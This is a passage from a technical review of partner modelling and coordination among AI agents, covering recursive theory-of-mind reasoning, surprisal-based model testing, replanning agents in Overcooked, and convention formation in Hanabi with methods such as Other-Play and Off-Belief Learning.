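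With partners of fixed order, follow the leader scored 70 or 75 points in the matrix game and took about 44 to 52 steps in Overcooked, close to the results of well-matched pairs. Hedge scored 70 to 73 points and took about 46 to 58 steps. The simulated agents in an earlier paper by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, also trusted each order according to how well it had predicted their partner.

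When both agents adapted, follow the leader scored 0. Two such agents start with the same record and change in the same way, so after a clash on A both consult the same predictor, for example the order-0 predictor. It predicts that the partner will switch, so both stay. Because that was wrong, both turn to the order-1 predictor, which predicts that the partner will stay, and both switch. All three predictors have now made one mistake each, and the cycle begins again. Two of these agents also needed 20.9 and 27.2 steps in the navigation tasks, though they managed with 51.2 in Overcooked.

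Two Hedge agents scored 68 points when they remembered one round. Each draws its predictor at random, so they soon draw different ones and make different choices. From then on, all three predictors forecast that the partner will repeat its choice.

In Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), *Theory of Mind*, two simulated learning agents played a game that rewarded them for coordinating, although each preferred a different outcome. Pairs of order-0 agents and pairs of order-1 agents failed to coordinate. Order-2 agents had to learn whether their partner was of order 0 or 1. When two of them played together, one typically concluded that its partner was of order 0, and the other that its partner was of order 1. Both were wrong, but they behaved like agents one order apart and coordinated well. Going beyond order 2 brought no advantage. In a competitive game, by contrast, the agent of higher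 order won.

### Depth or a broken tie?

In Mu and colleagues' matrix game, agents with an even order of reasoning switch after a clash and agents with an odd order stay, so coordination depends only on whether each agent's order is odd or even. By the same definitions, an order-3 agent would stay and would coordinate perfectly with an order-0 partner. The game therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that partners need matching depths of reasoning.

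This also limits what the adaptive agent can learn, because partners of order 0 and order 2 make the same choices. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of language models. In many standard games, different depths of reasoning lead to the same action, so a player's action cannot reveal how deeply it reasons.

An agent could do almost as well in this game without estimating its partner's order, by tossing a coin after every clash and repeating its choice after every success. Whatever its partner's order, it would have an even chance of ending the clash in each round, so it would lose one round on average and score about 70 points. Two coin-tossing agents would also average about 70, slightly more than two Hedge agents. Estimating the partner's order therefore saves at most one round on average in this game.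 It may help more in the navigation tasks, where the agents need several well-timed moves in a row.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general version of this point. If two agents draw independently from the same probability distribution over K options, they pick the same one with probability at least 1/K. With two options that is one half, so no rule that both agents share can beat the coin on the first try. With eight targets to divide between them, the chance of finishing in four steps without a clash is at most

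7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

Deeper reasoning about each other does not raise this limit if both agents reason identically from the same information. They need to differ in some way, such as through a role, a convention or a different history.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with pairs of identical language-model agents that had to take eight targets in at most ten steps. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, others only if both chose them at once. Every agent had a public label, "Leader" or "Follower". In their own method, Theory of Scene, an agent does not predict its partner. It works out from the task whether a target needs one agent or both, derives a division of labour for the whole team, and takes the part that goes with its label. The share of episodes completed was:

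| Method | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner prediction | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting the partner helped agents separate but made it harder for them to meet. When several targets looked equally good, each agent guessed independently which one the other would choose, and the guesses often differed. Labels such as "Leader" had no effect on their own because they don't specify which target to take. Part of the solution was to instruct every agent to go through the targets in a standard order. This works much like a convention, and a partner without the same instructions might divide the work differently.

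Predicting a partner can still help. In Overcooked, agents that predicted their partner served 1.41 times as many dishes as agents that did not, and agents using Theory of Scene served 1.67 times as many. When the predicting agents also received Theory of Scene's analysis of the task and the roles, they served 1.66 times as many. The analysis therefore improved on prediction alone, and adding prediction to it did no harm. But in the task where agents had to take targets together, the same combination completed only 68.7% of episodes.

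Two further results from Mu and colleagues support the same conclusion. In Overcooked, they paired several types of agent, including a policy from population-based training, a reinforcement-learning method with no explicit theory of mind. It averaged 49.1 steps, about as good as the two adaptive agents (48.1 and 49.2) and better than the fixed-order agents (56.0 to 64.6). They also added a third option to the matrix game, so that two of the three choices avoided a clash. Pairs one order apart scored between 46.5 and 74 points, and the others scored between 35.3 and 66. With a one-round memory, one pairing of orders 1 and 2 (46.5) scored below the pairings of orders 0 and 2 (64.2 and 66). It is unclear how much of this came from the extra option, because the researchers also made the language model's choices more random.

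### When the partner's reasons carry information

Deeper reasoning helps more when one agent knows something the other has to find out. In de Weerd and colleagues' game, a sender and a receiver each have to end up on their own goal square of a 3 × 3 grid, but only the sender knows where both goals are. The sender can communicate only through the path it takes to its own goal. The simulated pairs played until they had succeeded with every combination of goals. The table gives the average number of failed attempts before that point, for senders that simply preferred short paths and for senders that preferred short paths through the receiver's goal.

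| Order of sender and receiver | Short paths | Short paths through the receiver's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 1 and 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 1 and 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 2 and 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 144 | 0 |

Two order-0 agents did worse than chance because they drew opposite lessons from a failure. If the receiver wrongly went to square 6, the sender concluded that its path sends the receiver to square 6, while the receiver concluded that the path means any square except 6.

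The senders' preference for passing through the receiver's goal works like a convention. It did not help an order-0 receiver, which doesn't reason about why the sender chose a path, so the agents needed deeper reasoning to use the convention at all. An order-1 receiver can rule out as its goal every square that the path missed, and any square for which the sender would have had a shorter path. An order-2 sender anticipates this and picks a path that leaves only one possibility. This is a form of legible behaviour, which also requires a model of what the observer believes.

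The benefit of deeper reasoning depends on an agent's role. Being one order apart did not guarantee success in this game. With simple short paths, an order-1 sender and an order-0 receiver failed more often than two order-1 agents.

A simpler rule can sometimes replace the recursion. In *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) had 40 people play the receiver in a version of this game. The receivers identified their goal 78% of the time with an order-2 sender and 67% of the time with a sender that just made a surprising move to mark it. The difference was not statistically significant, though a further test gave weak evidence that the two senders were not equally good. Even the simpler sender assumes that its observer expects it to keep moving in a straight line towards its own goal.

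### Depth in training

Recursive reasoning can also shape how agents learn. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, used it to train agents for a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They wanted to avoid the arbitrary conventions that agents develop when they train only with each other. They trained agents of all levels at the same time, and the resulting agents played competitively with partners they had not trained with. They used the hierarchy to produce a readable policy, not to estimate a partner's depth of reasoning during play.

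Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for predicting what others believe. Each agent's network contains a layer that states its beliefs about the environment, and it also guesses the contents of that layer in every other agent. Its reward during training is

r = r_task − λ · (average error of these guesses)

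where λ sets how much the guesses count. The paper calls them second-order beliefs because they are beliefs about beliefs. In the numbering used above, this takes only order-1 reasoning. An ordinary training target would only make the guesses more accurate. As part of the reward, they also encourage an agent to seek out situations in which it can tell what the others believe, for example by keeping them in view. The method needs access to everyone's beliefs during training but not afterwards.

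Oguntola and colleagues tested belief layers and a prediction reward in a game where two teammates have to stay close to one of two landmarks without revealing to an opponent which one it is. The teammates scored 1.89 without belief layers, 2.21 when all agents had them, and 2.76 when the team also earned the prediction reward. When the opponent earned the reward instead, the teammates' score fell to 1.64. The researchers call these results preliminary. They are averages over five training runs in a single simple game, using the best settings for each variant. The scores also depend on both teamwork and deception, so a teammate that predicts the opponent's beliefs well may be better at misleading it but no better at coordinating with its partner.

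## What does a wrong prediction about a partner reveal?

A wrong prediction about a partner shows only that the observer thought another outcome was more likely. It doesn't necessarily mean the partner is hard to interpret, though observers often mispredict agents that are. The observer's model of the partner may be wrong, or the observer may not have been able to see enough. If the partner effectively chose at random, the prediction may be wrong even though the observer's model and information were good.

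### What can make a prediction fail

Suppose a soup is ready and the observer expects a cook to fetch a dish, but the cook walks past the dishes. The observer could be wrong about any of the four things a partner model covers, and there are at least three other explanations. Each tends to produce its own pattern of further errors:

| Cause | What may have happened | How the errors tend to continue |
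|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The cook is working on a different order | Until the cook finishes that order |
| Wrong belief | The cook has not seen that the soup is ready | Until the cook sees the pot |
| Wrong capability | The cook is slow at plating and leaves it to others | Whenever there is plating to do |
| Wrong reward | The cook dislikes this soup and will not serve it | With this soup, but not with others |
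| Changed plan | The cook was going for a dish, then noticed an empty pot | Suddenly, after a run of correct predictions |
| Limited view | Something the observer cannot see blocks the dishes | Whenever hidden events affect the cook |
| Random choice | The cook picks its next job by chance | At a steady rate, with no pattern |

One error fits all seven, and even a long series may not settle the matter, as with the cook who only ever fetched onions.

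Poor planning can also look like an unusual preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that have false beliefs or whose choices are inconsistent over time. A cook may keep intending to wash the dishes after the next soup, but put it off each time. An observer that assumes consistent planning will conclude that the cook does not care about clean dishes.

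An observer that knows its partner's goal for certain can still mispredict the partner's behavior. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies teams in which one agent sets sub-goals and another carries them out. The two sometimes interpreted the state of the task differently, even though the second agent was following its assigned sub-goal.

A partner that changes its plan can also make Bayes' rule fail. The rule multiplies the probabilities of all the actions seen so far, which assumes that one fixed behaviour produced them. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of a partner that switches at random between two behaviours, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the observer has seen both actions, each behaviour has a probability of zero and the rule can no longer be applied. Adding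 the probabilities solves this case, but it can leave the observer uncertain about a partner that never changes. If the partner always plays A, and the alternative is a behaviour that plays A and B equally often, the probability of the right behaviour settles at 2/3 instead of approaching 1.

Behaviour that looks random may also have a purpose. An agent that is still learning tries out actions to see what they lead to. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed 816 statements by people about how reinforcement-learning agents learn, and found that people often mistakenly thought an exploring agent was acting randomly, had no goal or was not learning. An artificial observer could make the same mistake if its partner model does not account for exploration.

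### Separating error from randomness

Researchers often use *surprisal* to measure how wrong a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the action it then saw, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An action given a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 3.32 bits.

Suppose a cook at a junction goes left or right with equal probability. A perfect model assigns each direction a probability of 0.5, so every move has a surprisal of 1 bit. No model can average less, because the cook's choice is random. A model that assigns 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right has a surprisal of 0.15 bits when the cook goes left and 3.32 bits when it goes right. Its average is 1.74 bits, and the extra 0.74 bits come from the model's error.

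This works for any partner. If p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) is the probability that the observer gives it, then

average surprisal = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) log₂ [ p(a) / q(a) ]

The first sum is the entropy of the partner's choices, which depends only on the partner. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the two partners and two models in this example, the results are:

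| Partner (left/right) | Model (left/right) | Average surprisal | From randomness | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The first and last rows both have an average surprisal of 1 bit, but in the first row the observer's model of an unpredictable partner is already as good as it can be, while in the last the model misses a strong habit. The observer therefore cannot tell from this average alone whether its model could be improved.

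The observer does not know p, so it cannot calculate the last two columns. But it can check whether its surprisal falls as it learns, because learning can remove error but not randomness. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, used this idea to decide what an observer should watch. They placed it in the middle of a virtual room, where it could only turn to look at other simulated agents. Some of these stood still, some moved back and forth, some moved at random, and others chased each other or went from object to object. An observer rewarded for high surprisal tends to keep watching the random agents, which never stop being surprising. Kim and colleagues instead rewarded

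error of an older model − error of the current model

where the older model is a running average of past versions. This reward is close to zero for agents that the observer already understands and for those it cannot learn to predict. In rooms with a mix of behaviours, the observer learned from fewer observations than all the rival methods in seven of eight experiments.

If the observer's prediction error falls, some of it was not due to randomness in the partner. If it doesn't fall, the partner may be random, or the observer may lack the right information or a suitable model. In one example, two agents shared a room. The first moved at random, and the second copied its path after a delay. An observer that watched only the second would find it as unpredictable as the first, but one that had watched both could predict the second exactly. So how interpretable an agent is depends on what its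 observer can see and remember.

### Testing a model against itself

An observer can also compare its errors with those it should expect if its model were right. If a 90/10 model were correct, the average surprisal would be 0.47 bits. If the observer measures an average of 1.74 bits over many moves, it can reject the model without knowing the partner's true probabilities.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) turned this approach into a statistical test that runs during the interaction. At every step, the observer samples actions from its model and scores both these and the partner's real actions. One score takes the probability the model gave to each action, divides it by the probability of the most likely action, and averages the result over time. For the 90/10 model, this score should be about 0.91 if the model is right, but about 0.56 if the partner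 actually chooses 50/50. The observer samples many action sequences to estimate how much the score varies by chance, and rejects the model if the partner's score would be too unusual under it. Because the sampled actions are as random as the model predicts the partner's to be, the test does not count that randomness as error.

Errors in a vague model are harder to detect. With a 50/50 model, each move has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit and the score is always 1, even if the partner goes left every time. A second score, which compares how often the partner takes each action with how often the model predicts it, would reveal the mistake. But if the partner strictly alternates between left and right, its action frequencies match the model, and the observer needs a score that accounts for the order of moves. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore let the observer combine several scores.

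The experiments consisted of 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the observer had a correct model of its partner in half of them. The partners acted with random probabilities that changed over time and did not depend on the observer. The test was right almost all the time when it used suitable scores, even with 20 possible actions, and each step took less than 10 milliseconds. The frequency score on its own rarely detected a wrong model, because the differences between these partners averaged out.

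Bayes' rule cannot replace such a test because, as Albrecht and Stone point out, a model can end up with all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong. An observer that keeps rejecting its model can build a new one or fall back on a plan that limits its losses whatever the partner does.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether surprising behaviour leads people to think that an agent's goal is none of the ones they know about. Participants saw part of a robot's route through an office and guessed its goal. They knew it might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. When the robot took a direct route to the coffee, 28 of 31 people guessed correctly. When it took a roundabout route that could no longer lead to the mail, 27 of 30 concluded that its goal was neither. By elimination,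 the roundabout route was strong evidence for coffee, but most people took it as evidence that they did not know the robot's goal.

Mathematically, "none of these" is a hypothetical partner that chooses every possible behaviour with the same small probability. This hypothesis becomes more probable if the real partner acts randomly, but also if it pursues an unlisted goal very efficiently, so the rise in probability doesn't distinguish the two cases.

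### Good predictions from a wrong model

A model of a partner can also be wrong even when its predictions match everything the partner does. Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the partner's behaviour is fixed and on the observer's list of possible behaviours, and the observer rules none of them out in advance, its predictions of what will happen eventually become correct. But they may be correct only for the situations the two agents actually encounter.

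In one example, two agents repeatedly choose between C and D. The partner starts by playing C, but each time the observer plays D, the partner may switch permanently to D. The probability of switching is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the observer does not know which. As long as the observer plays C, it predicts every move correctly but learns nothing about how its partner would react to a D. If the observer plays D once and the partner switches immediately, the observer's estimate of the chance that it has the less tolerant partner, the one more likely to switch, rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The estimate then stays at 0.83, because a partner that always plays D gives no further evidence.

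Something similar can happen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) recorded trained agents for 1,500 episodes in each of five layouts and built tables of how often each agent took each action in each situation. The simplest tables described a situation by what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and the directions to nearby objects. Others added what the partner was holding, where it was, or both. To test the tables, the researchers built copies of the agents that used the tables to choose actions.

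In all five layouts, the simplest table fitted the recordings best. In the layout where each cook had access to different equipment and neither could work alone, its error score was 650.5, compared with 745.5 for the most detailed table. Yet in that layout the copies needed to know where the partner was to cook well. Of two copies that always took the most frequent action, one lacked this information and spent 31% of its time in situations missing from its table, while the one with the most detailed table spent less than 1%. The error scores are not strictly comparable, because the tables also had to predict the next situation, which is easier when the description is coarse. This is a reason not to choose a partner model by its prediction error alone, since a model can score well by leaving out what makes a partner hard to predict.

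In two layouts where cooks could manage without each other, by contrast, copies that always took the most frequent action earned more than the original agents. They left out some of the originals' variation, so earning more didn't make them more faithful copies.

### Replanning only on a contradiction

A wrong prediction can be useful if it tells the observer that its own plan is out of date. Goel and colleagues built their language-model agent, BayesBeliefAgent, around this idea. It plays a version of Overcooked with burritos, in which each cook carries out *skills*, such as preparing rice or washing plates, that take several steps. The agent works as follows:

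1. It gives each skill a prior probability according to how often the partner seems to have completed it so far. It adds one to every count, so no skill starts at zero.
2. It takes the most probable skill as its estimate of what the partner is doing.
3. When the partner moves, the agent calculates how probable the partner's latest moves (up to ten) would be under that estimate. A result below 0.04 counts as a contradiction.
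4. Only then does it update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. If there was a contradiction, it may interrupt its own skill and ask the language model for a new one. It does so only if the old estimate had a probability of at least 0.65 and had stayed the same for three updates. It also waits six steps between interruptions.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because, after the update, a different skill may explain the new move well, and the contradiction would disappear before the agent could react to it.

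The threshold in step 3 applies to total surprisal, not just the part that comes from error. A probability of 0.04 corresponds to 4.6 bits, and a partner that chooses five times between two equally good moves reaches 5 bits even if the agent's estimate is right. The conditions in step 5 guard against some false alarms, since the agent will seldom form a confident, stable estimate of an erratic partner.

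Goel and colleagues paired the agent with 12 partners, each trained by reinforcement learning to prefer certain jobs. Partners in the first group of four differed in how much they preferred plating and washing, those in the second in how much they preferred chopping and potting, and those in the third in how much they preferred fetching particular ingredients. The baseline, ProAgent, also predicts its partner's intentions but does not interrupt a skill when the partner changes course. Both agents used GPT-4o, which has since been superseded.

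In the Open layout, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent identified the partner's skill with similar accuracy (0.79 and 0.78) but used that information differently. Goel and colleagues define the *belief-action gap* as the share of decisions in which an agent has the right estimate but chooses or continues a skill that does not complement its partner's. The gap was 0.20 for BayesBeliefAgent and 0.41 for ProAgent. Within three steps of a contradiction, BayesBeliefAgent had switched to a complementary skill 66% of the time and ProAgent 39%. Poor teamwork therefore does not prove that an agent has modeled its partner badly.

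The researchers chose one list of complementary skills in advance and used it in every layout and at every moment. Doing the same job as the partner therefore always counts as a failure, even if the kitchen needs two cooks on that job. The gap measures agreement with a sensible division of labour, which may not always be the best one.

To find out whether contradictions are a good signal for replanning, they compared them with three simpler triggers: a timer set to ten steps, a visible event (the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item), and a second language model that judges when to replan. A further version had no partner model at all. The table shows the average scores in four of the nine combinations of layout and partner group, with the number of replans per episode in brackets where the paper gives it:

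| Layout and partners | Contradiction | Timer | Event | Judge | No partner model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, first group | 1533 (2) | 1490 (43) | 1510 (169) | 1480 (119) | 1080 |
| Open, second group | 337 (2) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) | 274 |
| Ring, first group | 663 (2) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) | 212 |
| Ring, third group | 506 (9) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) | 607 |

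With the first group in the Open layout, BayesBeliefAgent matched the simpler triggers while replanning about twice per episode instead of 43 to 169 times, which saves many calls to a language model. But a plain timer did much better with the second group, so these results don't show that replanning after contradictions leads to better cooking. In the Ring layout with the third group, the version without a partner model had the highest average score, but this may be chance because its scores varied so widely (standard deviation 582).

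The benefit of interrupting is clearest in the Open layout. There, the full agent scored 343 points more with the first group and 310 more with the third than a version that had the same partner model but never interrupted a skill. In the other settings, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A smaller gap did not always mean a higher score. With the second group in the Open layout, ProAgent had a larger gap than BayesBeliefAgent (0.39 vs. 0.24) but scored higher (388 vs. 337).

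In the Forced Coordination layout, where the cooks depend on each other for every dish, interrupting hardly helped. The gap was 0.42 for BayesBeliefAgent and 0.47 for ProAgent. BayesBeliefAgent's average scores were between 9 and 18, while two reinforcement-learning agents, GAMMA and TALENTS, scored between 34 and 64. In seven of the nine combinations, at least one of these two beat all the language-model agents, including versions using the newer GPT-5.2, though once by only 3 points. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the language model's weakness as a planner, which would limit the benefit of knowing when to replan.

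BayesBeliefAgent also responds to every contradiction by looking for another skill on its fixed list. This suits a partner that has changed its plan. But if the partner is misinformed, or is doing something not on the list, the new estimate may be no better than the old one.

### Finding the part that is wrong

Agents that can communicate may be able to compare their views directly. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, the planner and the actor stated how they interpreted the task and resolved their differences. This improved coordination without anyone telling them the true state, but two agents can still agree on a wrong interpretation.

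An observer that cannot ask its partner questions has to experiment to find out whether its model of the partner is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test was much worse at detecting wrong models when partners reacted to the observer, because the observer's own habits brought out only part of their behaviour. Detection improved considerably when the observer acted at random, especially with partners whose behaviour followed a decision tree, since random actions led into branches the observer would otherwise not have seen.

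Choosing actions deliberately can be more efficient than acting at random. Suppose the cook has just walked past the dishes, and the observer considers three explanations equally likely. It can wait and watch the cook's next move, or it can draw the cook's attention to the finished soup. It expects the cook to turn back for a dish with these probabilities:

| Explanation | If the observer waits | If it points out the soup |
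|---|---|---|
| Has not seen that the soup is ready | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Wants to do another job | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moves at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The value of each test is the amount by which it should reduce the observer's uncertainty about the explanation:

expected information = H(outcome) − Σ P(e) H(outcome | e)

Here H is entropy in bits and e is an explanation. The second term is the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the observer knew the explanation, so a test whose outcomes have the same probabilities under every explanation provides no information. Waiting provides an expected 0.14 bits, and pointing out the soup provides 0.35.

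If the cook then turns back, the probability that it had not seen the soup rises to 0.60. If it walks on, the probability that it wants another job rises to 0.60. Either way, the probability that it moves at random stays at 0.33. Waiting is a better test for randomness, because only a random cook is likely to turn back unprompted. The observer may therefore need both tests, one to separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal and the other to separate both from randomness.

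Information is useful only if it could change what the observer does. If the observer would plate the soup itself under all three explanations, it should just do so. The planning method that Albrecht and colleagues analyse accounts for this by calculating, for each possible action, how the partner's response would change the observer's beliefs and what reward the observer could then get. This works only if the true explanation is on the list and the observer plans far enough ahead to benefit from what it learns.

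Testing a partner can also change how it behaves. In the game with C and D, the observer can only find out how tolerant its partner is by playing D, which may make the partner play D for the rest of the game.

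## Why are agents trained together hard for new partners to read?

Agents that train only with each other can settle on arbitrary signals that no outsider can work out. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with a fixed set of partners, and training rewards any way of acting that works among them. This can be a *convention*, which works only because all the partners follow it, like driving on the left. Agents from another training run may follow different conventions.

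### A hint with two meanings

Much of the research on such conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) as a test of reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team must play each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team gets a token back when a player discards a card or plays a 5. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and scores 0 if it loses all three. Otherwise it scores a point for each card played in order, up to 25.

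A hint of "red" shows the partner which of its cards are red. A player usually needs two hints to identify a card, one for colour and one for number, and the hint tokens soon run out. Agents trained through self-play find a shortcut. Suppose that early in training, one agent happens to hint red slightly more often when its partner's fourth card is playable. The partner then does slightly better by playing its fourth card after a red hint, which gives the first agent more reason to hint red in that situation. Eventually "red" means "play your fourth card", whatever colour that card is. In another training run, the agents may happen to settle on yellow instead of red, or the second card instead of the fourth.

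Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that two trained agents used the same hint differently. One hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, while the other took that hint as a request to play its second card.

### How insiders decode the signal

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the decoding of such signals into an explicit calculation. Their agents keep a *public belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden cards that uses only what all the players can see, so every player can compute the same one. Before each turn, a shared rule selects a plan that says what the acting player should do for each set of cards it might be looking at. The player follows the plan, and everyone updates the public belief:

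P(h | a) ∝ P(h) if the plan prescribes action a for cards h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent plans to hint red if its partner's fourth card is playable and to discard otherwise, and the probability that the card is playable is 0.3. For a partner that knows the plan, a red hint raises this probability to 1 and a discard lowers it to 0. An observer that does not know the plan learns only which cards are red from the hint. An observer that assumes the wrong plan does even worse, because it may permanently rule out the real hand.

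With a public belief, agents don't have to track beliefs about beliefs, as they do in an interactive POMDP. But every agent must know its partners' policies and share the random seeds that select the plans. In two-player self-play, the team averaged 24.17 points, about 9 more than the best previous learning agents. Its beliefs about the hidden hands had 40% less uncertainty than beliefs based only on *grounded* information, meaning what follows from the rules and the literal content of hints. A new partner that doesn't know the policy can use only the grounded information.

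### What a drop in cross-play measures

Researchers test for this problem with *cross-play*, in which agents that trained separately play together. For a game with two roles, the cross-play score of training runs A and B is

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

where J is the expected team score and A₁ is run A's policy for the first role. A method's cross-play score is the average over all pairs of different runs. Its self-play score is the average of J(A₁, A₂), where both policies come from the same run. The difference between the two scores shows how much the agents depend on having trained together.

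That difference can be large. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. A few misread hints are enough to cause such a drop, because playing three wrong cards ends the game with a score of zero.

Gessler and colleagues point out that a drop in cross-play can have causes other than clashing conventions. Some runs may have learned badly, or agents may fail in situations that their own partners never created. They illustrate the second cause with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob can always tell the animal from the bulb, whichever button Alice presses. Yet self-play agents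 failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

The same thing turned out to explain much of the trouble in the original Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more that started each episode from a situation collected in games between different agents. These ten still trained only in self-play, so they had no chance to agree on a convention with each other. The average scores were:

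| Layout | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

A cook that finds plates on an unusual counter may know what its partner wants and still not know what to do. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, so an ordinary agent whose partner uses the other one ends up in situations it has never met. Two layouts had no gap to begin with, and varied starts nearly closed it in a third. Even with varied starts, gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which could come from clashing conventions or from situations that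 the varied starts still missed.

### Removing arbitrary labels

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play to keep agents from relying on conventions that rest on interchangeable labels. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine, and score 1 with each other but only about 0.11 on average with agents from other training runs. The tenth lever is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

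To find such solutions, Other-Play trains an agent with relabelled versions of its partner:

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a random *symmetry*, a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. If one agent's red is the other's blue in one game and green in the next, a convention like "red means play your fourth card" no longer helps them score.

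Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training SAD agents instead to predict which of their own cards were playable or safe to discard raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores hardly changed.

Conventions that treat all colours alike survive Other-Play's relabelling of colours. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Numbers aren't interchangeable in Hanabi, so agents can also base signals on them. The method therefore assumes that a new partner has trained the same way, with the same list of symmetries, and even then the two may not be compatible. Somebody also has to supply that list, which is harder in a kitchen task, where the symmetries depend on the layout.

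### Taking actions at face value

A more radical answer is to stop agents from reading anything into each other's choices. In Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, an agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed policy π₀ had done it, but expects everyone to play well from now on. It values an action a, after a history h of its own observations and actions, by

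Q(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h, π₀) [ R(s, a) + V(s′) ]

where s is a possible state of the game, s′ is the state that follows, and V is the value of continuing with the policy π₁ that the agent is learning. At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random player is as likely to hint red with one hand in view as with another, so its choice of hint reveals nothing, and only the literal content is left. Red means red.

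The split between past and future lets agents inform each other on purpose. In a small test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or quit for 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Self-play agents use the light as a code, which scores 10 with a partner that uses the same code and −10 with one that uses the opposite. Off-belief agents give up 5 points to show the animal and score 5 with each other every time. An agent that reasons one level above a random partner, as in level-k reasoning, quits for 1 point because it expects Bob to act at random even after seeing the animal.

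In Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. The SAD agents' private conventions helped them score about 3 points higher than first-level agents in self-play, but they scored about 18 points lower with partners they had not trained with.

Repeating the procedure brings some conventions back in a controlled way. Second-level agents interpret past actions as those of a first-level agent, which shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If such a partner passes up an apparently good move, it probably knows something that makes the move bad. Hu and colleagues went up to the fourth level and also tried the agents with three bots they had not trained with. Rank Bot signals mainly with numbers, Colour Bot mainly with colours, and Clone Bot imitates recorded human play. The average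 scores were:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Colour Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
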